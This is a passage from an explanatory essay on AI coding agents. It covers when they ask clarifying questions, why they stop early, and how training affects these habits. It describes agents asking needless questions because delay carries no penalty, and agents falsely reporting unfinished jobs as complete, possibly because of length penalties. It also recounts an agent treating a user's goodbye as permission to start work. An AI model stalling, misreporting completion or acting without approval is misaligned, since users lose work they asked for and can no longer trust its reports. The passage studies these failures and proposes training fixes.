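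This reverses the March sales example, because here a mistake is penalized and a question is not. Users might find the behavior hard to detect because each question looks like the start of a proper insert sequence. But Composer produced the question because delay was safe, whether or not the task required the answer.

An agent may also stop without asking anything and report that a job is finished when parts of it are not. Some people who give agents very long tasks say this regularly causes them trouble, even when they have told the agent exactly when to stop. One hypothesis is that it comes from length penalties, where a developer subtracts a little reward for each step to save money. Suppose passing a check earns a reward of 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and an agent has a 60 per cent chance of passing if it stops now. Another 30 steps would raise the chance to 80 per cent. They would add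 0.2 to its expected reward but subtract 0.3 in penalties, so the agent gets more reward on average by stopping, even if those steps would cost the user only a few pence and the user would much rather it continued.

The hypothesis is plausible, but there are others. A model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, and in training it may have learned to finish before it reached the limit. An unreliable agent may also stop early without any special tendency to stop. An agent that decides to continue can still stop later, but a decision to stop ends the run. If an agent has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it has finished each time it considers whether to stop, it will stop early in about 64 per cent of jobs with 50 such decisions.

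A developer could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model that differ only in the length penalty, then giving both jobs much longer than any in their training. No published experiment seems to have done this. The anecdotes are also mixed. In one, an agent proposed a plan and asked if it sounded good, and the user said goodbye and mentioned being busy. The agent took this as permission and started work.

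Early stopping of this kind is worse for the user than a needless question, which at least shows that the job is unfinished. After a false report of completion, the user has to discover the problem without any sign from the agent that something needs fixing.

### Does agent training wear the habit away?

It is hard to demonstrate that training erodes a model's habit of asking questions, because the model must have had the habit to begin with. The best evidence comes from the diagnosis study and the run in which the model stopped asking second questions, and both concern training that rewarded results in a narrow task. CIGAsk's starting model never asked before reinforcement learning, and rewarding only correct answers slightly raised how often it asked. For models like that one, it is more accurate to say that training on results fails to teach the habit.

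The evidence that training can teach models to ask is stronger. Training worked with several kinds of reward, and in the 32-billion-parameter model the improvement carried over to a different type of work. Large commercial models have probably learned to ask too, given the rise in HiL-Bench scores and Anthropic's finding that Claude Code stops to ask more often on complex tasks than people interrupt it. Their developers haven't published enough to show which part of the training is responsible. Teaching models not to ask when a request is clear has proved harder, partly because several of these methods included no clear requests in the training.

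Nearly all the questions that these experiments rewarded asked for missing facts, not for permission to do something like delete Owen's branch. A developer could also build practice tasks for permission, with a simulated owner for each piece of work. The agent would lose points for making an irreversible change without the owner's approval, and fewer points for asking about an irreversible change that the request already covered.
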